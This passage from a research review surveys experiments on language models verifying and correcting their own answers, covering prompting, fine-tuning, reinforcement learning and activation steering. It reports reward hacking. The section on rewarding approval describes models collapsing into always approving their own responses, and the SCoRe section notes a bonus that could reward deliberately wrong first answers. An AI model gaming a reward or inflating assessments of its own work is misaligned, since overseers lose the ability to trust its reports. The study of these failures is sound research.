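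When the models had to invent questions rather than find existing ones, the success rate rose only from 17% to 28%. It would have reached 31% if the replacements had succeeded as often as the first attempts. The model repeated the same kind of mistake in 81% of the failures that the researchers classified. The graders agreed only moderately with human reviewers, so the exact rates are uncertain.

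### Checking one fact at a time

A model that rereads its draft may repeat the draft's errors. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this with a four-step method. The model writes a draft, writes questions to test its claims, answers those questions, and revises the draft to match the answers. In their example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but answered Chicago when asked separately where she was born.

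"Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models" tested several versions of its method on Llama 65B, an open model that had only been pretrained, with worked examples in the prompt. One task asked for lists of people with a given profession and birthplace. The drafts averaged 0.59 right names and 2.95 wrong ones. When the model could see the draft while answering its verification questions, the final lists averaged 0.41 right and 0.98 wrong. Hiding the draft during this step removed more of the wrong names, leaving 0.38 right and 0.68 wrong.

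The method worked because the model answered individual questions more accurately than it wrote lists. Only about 17% of the names in its drafts were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. Open questions such as "Where was she born?" gave better results than yes-or-no questions, and ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever claim a yes-or-no question contained.

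On biographies, the share of supported facts rose from 56% to 71% after checking, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. The average biography therefore went from roughly 9.3 supported and 7.3 unsupported facts to 8.8 supported and 3.5 unsupported. These results come from the best version, which used an additional prompt to compare each verification answer with the draft. Without that step, the share of supported facts was 64%.

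*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that Chain-of-Verification may confirm wrong answers when it has no outside data, especially in specialised fields. In the original Chain-of-Verification experiments, a system that could search still did better than the method on very rare facts.

### Adding "Wait"

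Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, prolonged a model's reasoning without asking it to check its work. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, they blocked the token that ends reasoning and added "Wait". In one example, the model counted two Rs in "raspberry", continued after "Wait", and corrected the count to three.

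Adding "Wait" to extend the model's reasoning raised its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30. The choice of word may not matter much. With two extensions, the model solved one more problem with "Wait" than with "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no added word. On graduate-level science questions, all three words gave the same score, 59.6%, up from 57.6%. Further extensions eventually stopped helping and could send the model into loops.

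*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) examined how individual answers changed in four other models. The first "Wait" left between 70% and 99% of answers unchanged, and accuracy rose by at most 1.7 points. Some answers switched back and forth. For example, one model first called 9.11 larger than 9.8, corrected itself after one "Wait", and returned to the wrong answer after another. To benefit reliably, an operator would have to know when to stop, and an answer key again provides that information.

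### Errors in the model's own text

"Wait" has a much larger effect when researchers plant an error that the model can fix. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui put the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, then let the model continue. The mistakes ranged from trivial errors, such as "The answer is 3" in response to a question about 1 + 1, to faulty steps in longer mathematical solutions.

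Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own ÷ accuracy when the error is the user's).

The blind spot is the percentage drop in a model's recovery rate when an error is in its own text instead of the user's. A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's text and 20% of the same errors in its own has a blind spot of 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% on average. The table shows average accuracy after an error in the model's own text, with a related reasoning model for comparison.

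| Model | Nothing added | "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 90% | 91% |
| Phi-4 | 33% | 70% | 71% |
| Qwen3-14B | 12% | 87% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5% | 79% | 89% |

The conversation format may cause some of the blind spot. A model normally replies to a user's message but stops after finishing its own answer, and adding "Wait" makes stopping less natural. Every answer in the test contains an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

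*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that every model it tested sometimes recovered from errors planted in its reasoning. The planted errors still lowered success rates by an average of 78 percentage points in models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and 42 points in larger ones.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. People who write example answers usually submit polished text, so models see few examples of someone making a mistake and correcting it. In five common fine-tuning datasets, the median response contained no correction markers such as "Wait" or "However". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the median response contained 30 markers in one and 170 in the other.

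To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, more than 98% of them from non-mathematical subjects. The blind spot fell by 76% on the mathematical tests. This supports the idea that training data contributes to the blind spot and suggests that the habit of correcting errors transfers across subjects, although the examples taught reasoning as well as correction.

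Errors that models make themselves are much harder for them to catch. When Tsui presented models with their own uncorrected errors as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They could have corrected the errors they caught, but had not. The rest may be beyond their knowledge, or they may have missed them again.

Reasoning models have almost no blind spot for planted errors, but they rarely correct their own first answers. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They marked each point where a model reached a possible answer and compared that answer with the next one. More than 90% of the further reasoning left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% corrected a wrong answer.

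Those percentages understate how useful checking was, because many first answers were already right. Reasoning after the first answer improved accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. If 75% of first answers were right, a gain of 3.5 points would mean that this reasoning fixed a net 14% of the errors. These figures also exclude corrections the models made before their first answer. Still, the later reasoning took 17% to 48% of the tokens, and the models did more of it on easy problems than on hard ones.

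### Telling an agent to write tests

Coding agents can check their work by running tests as well as by rereading it. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking agents to write new tests helps them solve more problems. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues that people have screened for quality.

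Without special instructions, models varied widely in how often they wrote tests, and this was not consistently related to how many issues they solved. GPT-5.2 wrote a new test file for 2.4% of issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote one for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Chen and colleagues then told two models to write test files and two others not to.

| Model | Instruction | Runs with new test files | Issues solved | Change in input tokens |
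|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 2% → 96% | 359 → 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 62% → 98% | 371 → 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 98% → 30% | 317 → 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 88% → 15% | 300 → 291 | −33% |

The instructions changed how often the agents wrote tests, but no change in the number of issues solved was statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it solved 27 new issues and no longer solved 27 others. Each agent tried each issue only once per prompt, so ordinary variation between runs could explain these differences.

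The content of the tests may explain why writing more of them did not help. Most of their statements printed values for the agent to inspect, and far fewer checked a condition automatically. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote tests for issues it solved, it averaged 20 print statements and five automatic checks. An agent that has misunderstood an issue can also write a test that repeats the misunderstanding.

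These results do not show that testing is useless, because agents told not to write new test files could still run the project's existing tests or short commands. The 95% interval for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so it includes a loss that would matter in practice. On the 373 issues where DeepSeek stopped writing test files, it lost 49 solutions and gained 28. It recovered part of this net loss on other issues, and picking out one group after the experiment can mislead, but the pattern is a reason to repeat the experiment with more runs.

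### Permission to leave the code alone

Sometimes a check should lead an agent to do nothing. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified for bugs that had already been fixed. The right response was to leave the code unchanged, although agents could add tests or comments. When prompted with only the bug report, five models made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

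Gloaguen and colleagues varied the prompt for two of the models and also varied the signals available to the agent. In the favourable condition, the agent could see the project's change history, which ended with the fix, and could run the code immediately. In the unfavourable condition, the history was removed and the agent had to install the software it needed. The table shows how often each agent correctly left the code alone.

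| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6, favourable | Sonnet 4.6, unfavourable | GPT-5.4 mini, favourable | GPT-5.4 mini, unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the code to fix this | 56.5% | 42.5% | 36.5% | 30.5% |
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 50.0% | 60.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | – | 47.5% | – |
| Reproduce it, then fix it or change nothing | 80.5% | 72.9% | 88.5% | 85.0% |

With the plain bug report, adding a correct test for the bug to the favourable condition raised the rates to 72.7% for Sonnet and 70.0% for GPT-5.4 mini, but this helped less than permission to change nothing. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased its rate only from 61.5% to 65.8%, which was not statistically significant.

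Records of Sonnet's actions show where the prompts differed. GPT-5.4 classified these actions and made some mistakes, so the first two rows are approximate.

| Sonnet 4.6, favourable condition | Bug report only | Reproduce, then fix | Reproduce, then fix or change nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to reproduce the bug before editing | 42.5% | 70.0% | 81.5% |
| Recognised that the bug was already fixed | 68.0% | 79.5% | 81.0% |
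| Left the code alone | 65.0% | 65.5% | 80.5% |

Asking Sonnet to reproduce the bug made it check more often and recognise more often that the bug was already fixed, but it still edited the code about as often as before. Also telling it that it could leave the code unchanged barely improved recognition further, but made it less likely to edit code it had recognised as already fixed.

Permission to change nothing did no measurable harm when the bug was still fully present. Sonnet solved 72.0% of ordinary issues with the plain bug report and 72.5% with that permission. GPT-5.4 mini solved 60.8% and 65.5%, respectively.

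Gloaguen and colleagues tested the agents on 150 issues that a weaker model had tried and failed to fix, with its faulty patch left in the code. Sonnet wrongly left the code unchanged in 70.7% of cases when given the plain bug report and 81.3% when also given permission to change nothing. GPT-5.4 mini's rate rose from 77.3% to 93.6%. Under each prompt, both agents left faulty fixes alone at least as often as correct ones, although the faulty fixes came from harder issues.

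With the plain bug report, Sonnet solved 8.7% of the issues that had a faulty patch and GPT-5.4 mini solved 5.3%. On the same issues without the patch, they solved 27.3% and 24.4%.

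## Experiments that train models to check their work

Prompts can make a model check its work more often without making it better at finding its own errors. Training might do both, but early attempts mostly taught models to keep their original answers.

### Copying corrections

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, began with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which solved 52.6% of 500 competition mathematics problems on its first attempt. When they asked it to correct any errors in its answers, its accuracy fell to 41.4%.

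The researchers tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). One trained the model on its own successful corrections, in which a wrong first answer led to a right second one. The other trained it on wrong answers paired with right answers that it had written separately. They also tried adding pairs in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to keep its first answer. The table includes SCoRe, the reinforcement learning (RL) method they developed afterwards. The table's last two columns are shares of the answers that were wrong or right at first, calculated from the published rates.

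| Training | First answer | After review | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| SFT on successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| The same, plus right–right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| SFT on wrong–right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| The same, plus right–right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
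| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

No version of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixed many more wrong answers than the model did without it. Where SFT helped, the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. One version never changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one.

One cause was a mismatch between the errors in the training examples and the errors the trained model made. As SFT went on, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of old first attempts and worse at correcting its new ones. The same thing happened with code. SFT on wrong–right pairs raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when it reviewed its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. Schulman's argument about copying someone else's hedges also applies here, although the model is copying an earlier version of itself.

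The other cause was that models collapsed into making no real change to their first answers. RL that rewarded only the second answer also had this problem. A model can score well on the training problems by correcting a bad first answer, but it can also do so without learning to correct anything, by getting the first answer right and repeating it.

### Rewarding the improvement

SCoRe trains in two stages. The first rewards the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift from those of the original model, so it can gain only by improving on them. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

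bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If α is 2, the second answer earns 3 for correcting an error, 1 for staying right, 0 for staying wrong and −2 for spoiling a right answer.

A model could gain under this reward by getting its first answer wrong on purpose, because a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 in total for both answers, while two right answers earn 2. There is no sign that the model did this, since first-answer accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus. The gain from review was 4.4 points with the full method, 2.6 without the bonus, and 2.2 without the first stage.

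Kumar and colleagues report that reviewing its answers lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones, and 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers. The results on code are better evidence that the model learned to find errors. When tested on different programming problems from those used in training, the trained model fixed 32% of wrong programs, compared with 17% for the untrained model.

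SCoRe also beat voting alone with the same number of responses, which some prompted methods had failed to do. With 32 solutions per mathematics problem, voting alone raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Using 16 solutions as first attempts and 16 as corrections, then voting, raised it by 10.5 points.

### Habits that reinforcement learning can build on

SCoRe relied on a separate instruction to recheck the answer, and Kumar and colleagues used it to train models for only one round of correction. Reasoning models, which have since replaced that design, check their work and change their approach within one long response. Some, such as DeepSeek-R1, learned to do this through RL that rewards only the final answer.

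Some models gain much less than others from the same training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used RL to train two small models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

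Before RL, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches more often than Llama did. To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama on examples written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then repeated the RL. With examples that showed the habits, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. With examples that contained empty reasoning, or placeholder text as long as real reasoning, Llama stayed at 30% to 35%, so extra length alone did not help.

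In another version, every example showed the habits but ended in a wrong answer. Llama did just as well after RL as it had with examples that included correct solutions. This is the clearest evidence that the model learned a way of working from the added examples. It then learned from the rewards in RL which attempts succeeded. As with abstention, RL could strengthen the habit only once the model sometimes showed it.

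Gandhi and colleagues used SFT only to prepare the model for RL, which then trained it on its own errors. This helps explain why SFT on corrections had worked poorly for Kumar and colleagues.

However, the experiment can't separate the effect of checking from that of backtracking (dropping an approach that isn't working), because every set of examples that taught particular habits included backtracking. Countdown also makes checking unusually easy, since the player only has to compare a total with the target. Late in training, Qwen largely stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another. Counting explicit checks would therefore have underestimated how much it was testing its answers.

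Gandhi and colleagues then looked for a source of these habits outside the game. They selected mathematical web pages that showed the habits, had a larger model rewrite the pages as questions with reasoning and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. After RL on Countdown, this Llama matched Qwen. Training on a control set of the same size, selected to contain few of these habits, produced little improvement. It is encouraging that the habits carried over from general mathematics to a number game, though the two are fairly similar.

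### Training on verdicts

RL for right answers encourages checking only indirectly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, rewarded models for judging their own answers correctly. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model writes eight answers to each of 128 mathematics questions, and a program marks them against an answer key.
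2. The program discards malformed and overlong answers, along with any question that the model got wrong all eight times.
3. From the rest, it picks 128 answers spread across many questions, half of them right and half wrong.
4. The model reads each question with its answer and judges whether the answer is right. It earns a reward if its verdict matches the key.

Most answers are wrong early in training, so without the balance in the third step, a model could earn high rewards by rejecting everything. Collecting new answers at every step keeps the errors in line with those the model currently makes, which avoids the mismatch that hurt SFT. The model gets no reward for solving problems.

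Chen and colleagues compared this with ordinary RL that rewards right answers and with a method that alternates between the two. The table shows how accurately Qwen2.5 models judged solutions written by another model, and what share of problems they solved themselves across six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Correct verdicts | Problems solved | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5 billion parameters** | | | |
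| None | 45.6% | – | – |
| Right answers | 46.0% | 20.2% | 1,604 |
| Right verdicts | 62.3% | 21.7% | 1,227 |
| Alternating | – | 22.7% | – |
| **3 billion parameters** | | | |
| None | 59.8% | – | – |
| Right answers | 55.2% | 28.5% | 3,273 |
| Right verdicts | 65.7% | 29.5% | 1,936 |
| Alternating | – | 29.4% | – |
| **7 billion parameters** | | | |
| None | 64.5% | – | – |
| Right answers | 68.8% | 38.9% | 4,458 |
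| Right verdicts | 69.5% | 38.4% | 1,152 |
| Alternating | – | 40.3% | – |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to check answers helps a model solve problems, but that learning to solve problems does not teach it to check. The second conclusion holds for the two smaller models but looks doubtful for the largest, which has 7 billion parameters. Training that model to solve problems improved its verdicts by 4.4 points, almost as much as training it to check did.

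The second half is more surprising, but ordinary RL was not a strong baseline for the smallest model. With a vote among its answers, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 52.2% of the problems in MATH500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, and ordinary RL raised this only to 54.2%. The averages also hide some cases where verdict training did worse than ordinary RL. On one 2025 competition, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 11.7% of problems after verdict training and 18.1% after ordinary RL.

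Alternating between the two rewards beat ordinary RL at every model size. Combining them within each training step was less reliable and lowered the largest model's average to 37.2%.

Better verdicts also made voting more useful. After verdict training, counting the smallest model's own verdicts in the vote raised its MATH500 score from 55.2% to 56.4%. After ordinary RL, counting them lowered the score from 54.2% to 53.0%.

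Chen and colleagues also tested whether the models could catch errors while reasoning. They had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, then asked the models to continue. The verdict-trained model recovered much more often than the untrained one, while ordinary RL improved recovery only marginally. Tsui's experiments showed that models catch planted mistakes more easily than their own, so this test probably overstates how many real errors the training would catch.

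### When approval becomes the reward

Those verdicts are graded against an answer key, but many tasks don't have one. An alternative is to reward the model when it approves its own response. Dash and colleagues tried this with instructions that have several requirements, such as writing three bullet points, mentioning Paris and avoiding the word "travel". The reward was the share of requirements that the model judged its response to have met. This was the run that ended in the always-yes collapse, with a loss of about 19 points.

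They attribute the collapse partly to what they call gradient coupling, because the same weights write the response and judge it.

Suppose the responses meet 60% of requirements, and the model approves 90% of the met requirements and 30% of the unmet ones. The reward is 0.66. If the model learns to meet 80% of requirements, the reward rises to 0.78. If it instead starts approving 80% of unmet requirements, the reward rises to 0.86 even though the responses are no better.

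A frozen copy of the starting model is a useful comparison because training cannot make it more lenient. With that copy as the judge, the score was almost unchanged after 200 steps, at 73.8%. The starting model's judgement was too weak to improve the model, and it became harmful when it was allowed to change during training.

To stabilise the training, Dash and colleagues trained the judge on labelled examples, took several votes on each requirement, and reused recent responses on which the votes mostly agreed. They also penalised approvals within responses that had failed overall. The best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps. Using a separate, larger model as the judge gave 85.0% after 500 steps, and using a program that applied exact rules gave 88.9%. Although the runs differed in length, training with the outside judges produced much better results.

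Judging one requirement at a time also helped. When a separate 20-billion-parameter model judged whole responses, it was 1.4 times as likely to approve a response that was fully correct as one that wasn't (48% versus 34%). When it judged single requirements, it was 3.1 times as likely to approve a requirement that was met as one that wasn't (87% versus 28%).

### Paying for an honest assessment

Mathematical proofs raise the same problem, because a correct final answer doesn't show that the argument is sound. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that a model asked to write and then assess a proof tended to call it correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

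The verifier was first trained to match experts' grades of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each proof. A verifier can give a flawed proof the right grade while inventing the flaw, so a second verifier was trained to check whether the reported flaws were real. Including that check in the first verifier's reward raised the average quality score of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its grades less accurate.

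The proof-writing model then learned to produce a proof and an assessment together. Its reward, provided the response follows the required format, is

0.76 × grade + 0.24 × (1 − |self-grade − grade|) × quality,

where the verifier supplies the grade and "quality" is the score for the assessment. The table assumes a quality of 1.

| Verifier's grade | Model grades itself 0 | Model grades itself 0.5 | Model grades itself 1 |
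|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

For any given proof, the model's reward is highest when its assessment agrees with the verifier's. Admitting a fatal flaw yields a reward of 0.24, while repairing it before finishing can yield up to 1.00, so the reward favors fixing flaws over only reporting them. The model gets no reward for approving its own work unless the verifier agrees, which removes the incentive behind the collapse into always saying yes. The remaining risk is that the model learns to satisfy a verifier that makes mistakes.

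Shao and colleagues tested the model on 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It revised each proof until it gave itself full marks or had made eight attempts. Proofs improved as the limit on attempts rose, and those the model graded highest were better than its average proof. The verifier that guided the training also scored these proofs, so the results are not independent.

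Human experts graded the competition results. The model solved five of the six problems in the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs and 64 assessments of each proof, then refined the proofs for up to 16 rounds. These results are good evidence that trained checking can guide a long search, but they don't show how much checking adds to a single response.

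### Judging the answer or the reasoning

Ordinary RL can improve one kind of self-checking while damaging another. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), researchers started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on 14 million examples, then used RL to train it in a single field or in all five fields together. Each resulting model judged its own responses to questions in mathematics, coding, science and instruction following, seeing either the final answer alone or all of the reasoning.

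| Training after SFT | Judging the answer | Judging the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Coding | 73.9 | 77.5 |
| Science | 75.4 | 83.2 |
| Instruction following | 77.4 | 79.0 |
| Using tools | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| All five together | 73.9 | 58.1 |

Models that were better at the tasks tended to be better at judging answers (correlation 0.63) but worse at judging reasoning (−0.53). The size of these effects is uncertain because the correlations are based on a handful of models, and each model judged a different set of responses.

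Most of the large drop after mixed training came from instruction following, where the score for judging the reasoning fell from 72.3 to 27.5, and from science, where it fell from 73.4 to 42.6. The researchers suggest that reasoning about instructions often contains a plan, such as writing exactly three bullet points, and that the judge approves the plan without detecting that the output departs from it.

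That explanation doesn't fit the mixed model well, because the model followed the instructions on about 93.5% of that benchmark's prompts. If the score is the share of correct verdicts, it would have scored about 93.5 by approving every response. A score of 27.5 would mean that it rejected most of its good responses or failed to give usable verdicts, which may be less familiar failures than approving too much.

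Merging the weights of models trained separately in each field avoided most of the damage. The merged model scored 80.6 for judging answers and 82.3 for judging reasoning, and its task performance was similar to the mixed model's. Mixed training used only 58.3% as many processor hours as training and merging the separate models.

### Checks that find nothing

A model that has learned to check its work may do so even when checking is unlikely to help. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to classify the reasoning steps of several models on mathematics problems. Often, about a third of the steps were reflections on the model's own work. For Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of these reflections rechecked an earlier result, and 85% to 95% of the rechecks confirmed it. Reflection was most common on MATH500, which is easier than the competition sets.

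As with the later reasoning that Kang and colleagues studied, rare corrections can still have value, since one slip can ruin a long solution.

Long and colleagues measured the value of rechecks by interrupting them. Whenever a model began a recheck, they inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking. In a selective version, they first looked up the 30 most similar rechecks among about 10,000 past ones, and interrupted only if more than 80% of those 30 had changed nothing. The table shows averages across five mathematics benchmarks.

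| Model | Accuracy, no interruption | All rechecks interrupted | Selective interruption | Change in length, all | Change in length, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% | −11.4% | −8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 66.7% | 64.2% | 65.8% | −11.0% | −7.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2% | 83.5% | −12.7% | −8.9% |

Interrupting every recheck lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points, so the rechecks were doing some good. Selective interruption left accuracy roughly unchanged. Its small gains on two models are not convincing, because two of the benchmarks are competitions with only 30 problems each. Long and colleagues' headline saving of up to 20.3% comes from interrupting every recheck on MATH500. Selective interruption saved at most 16.8%.

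Chen and colleagues' models trained on verdicts wrote shorter solutions than those trained for right answers, and the largest used about a quarter as many tokens as its counterpart. They attribute this to the models learning to check more selectively. The explanation may be simpler: RL for right answers can make responses longer, as it did for Qwen on Countdown, and training on verdicts gives a model no comparable reason to lengthen its solutions.

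### How far trained checking carries

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, tested whether training on school mathematics transfers to harder problems. In each of five rounds, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote solutions to GSM8K problems and was trained on those that passed a filter. The strictest filter was a program that recomputed the arithmetic, looked for contradictory intermediate values and applied simple rules, such as rejecting negative numbers of people. It discarded 34% of the solutions with correct answers, including one that contained the line 9 × 5 = 50 but still reached the correct answer of 45.

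| Solutions kept for training | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 80.5% | 45.5% |
| One at random per problem | 73.2% | 41.4% |
| Those with the right answer | 85.8% | 46.2% |
| Those with the most common answer | 85.1% | 48.0% |
| Right answer and sound steps | 91.0% | 51.2% |

The improvement from the strictest filter carried over to MATH500, but this isn't transfer of self-checking, because an outside program did all the checking and the model learned from the solutions that passed. The model may have become better at reasoning without becoming better at finding its own errors.

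The length limit also complicates the result. Zhang cut off test answers at 2,048 tokens. In Long and colleagues' experiments, a larger Qwen3 model averaged 4,939 tokens on MATH500 and solved 95.8% of it, so the cutoff probably explains much of the low starting score in Zhang's test. The training solutions had at most 1,536 tokens, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to finish before the cutoff. All the filters had the same limit on training solutions, so the strictest filter's five-point lead over keeping every right answer is better evidence than its gain over the untrained model.

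The tool-use model in *To Mix or To Merge* offers more direct evidence. It was trained on office tasks that require several calls to software tools. Afterwards, its score for judging its own reasoning rose from 91.8 to 95.3 in mathematics, from 73.4 to 81.1 in science and from 72.3 to 88.5 in instruction following. Its accuracy on the same mathematics competition barely changed, from 56.0% to 57.6%, so better problem-solving is unlikely to explain the mathematics improvement. The researchers suggest that because tools return results at every step, the model has to keep comparing its expectations with those results. The finding comes from one small model and needs repeating, but it is the best sign so far that checking learned on one kind of task can help on others.

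Developers of larger agents already build checking into their training data. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes keeping a web search example only if it verified every condition in the question, so that the model would not learn to guess from partial evidence. For coding, the team kept only runs that fixed the issue and preserved existing functions, then removed redundant or speculative actions. That last step could discourage checking, because a passing test doesn't change the code and may look redundant. The finished model scored 73.1% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, but that score reflects the whole training programme, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the checking examples.

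## Experiments that change internal activations

Much of the training work is based on the idea that models already have usable information about their own uncertainty. Steering can test this idea by changing a model's activations directly.

### Finding and adding a direction

Steering adds αv to a model's activations at a chosen layer, where v is a direction and α is the strength. The direction is usually the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, often recorded at each prompt's last token. Many researchers scale v to length 1.

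Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose two hesitant questions give activations of (3, 3) and (5, 3), and two confident ones give (0, −1) and (2, −1). The averages are (4, 3) and (1, −1), so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8).

An activation's position along v is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in v. The hesitant average lies at 4.8 and the confident average at −0.2, so the midpoint is 2.3. A new question with an activation of (1, 1) lies at 1.4, on the confident side. Adding 2v moves it to (2.2, 2.6), which lies at 3.4, on the hesitant side. Adding 20v would move it to 21.4, far outside the range of the examples, and changes that large can make a model's text incoherent.

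The direction also picks up any other difference between the two sets. If the first number tracked whether a question was about films and the second tracked doubt, v would push the model towards films as well as doubt. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, reduced this problem with pairs of questions that differ in only one phrase. In one pair, both questions are about when the film *Casino Royale* came out, but only one includes the year 2006. Directions from such pairs changed abstention more than directions from unrelated sets of questions did.

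### Adding doubt where answers vary

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that controls how much doubt a model expresses. They had Llama 3.1 70B rate the doubt in answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and built each model's direction from the questions whose answers had the highest and lowest ratings. Adding the direction made answers more hesitant, and subtracting it made them less so. A direction built from TriviaQA also worked on NQ-Open and PopQA.

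The direction controls wording but doesn't identify which answers deserve doubt. On TriviaQA, the doubt Llama 3.1 8B expressed correlated at 0.59 with how much the meaning of its answers varied between samples, but on PopQA the correlation was only 0.05.

Ji and colleagues therefore measured that variation separately. When a detector flagged an answer as probably wrong, they set the steering strength to the variation minus the expressed doubt, with both on a common scale. If the answer already expressed enough doubt, the strength was zero. The table shows the shares of questions before and after steering, averaged over the three datasets.

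| Model | Wrong and confident | All wrong answers | Right answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 32.4% → 25.7% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 46.9% → 35.4% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 48.1% → 43.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 29.7% → 27.0% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

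For Llama 3.1 8B, confident errors fell by about ten per 100 questions. On balance, the model declined about seven of those questions and hedged its answers to the other three. It also declined about two questions that it had answered correctly. Under the scoring rule with threshold t, these changes raise the model's score when t is above 0.24. The scores of all four models rise when t is above about 0.3.

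Some of the improvement did not depend on the direction. When Ji and colleagues replaced the direction with random vectors for the flagged answers, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of confident errors on TriviaQA fell from 23.3% to 20.1%. The real direction lowered it to 19.0%. The direction mattered more on NQ-Open, where random vectors lowered the rate from 40.2% to 35.2% and the real direction lowered it to 26.2%.

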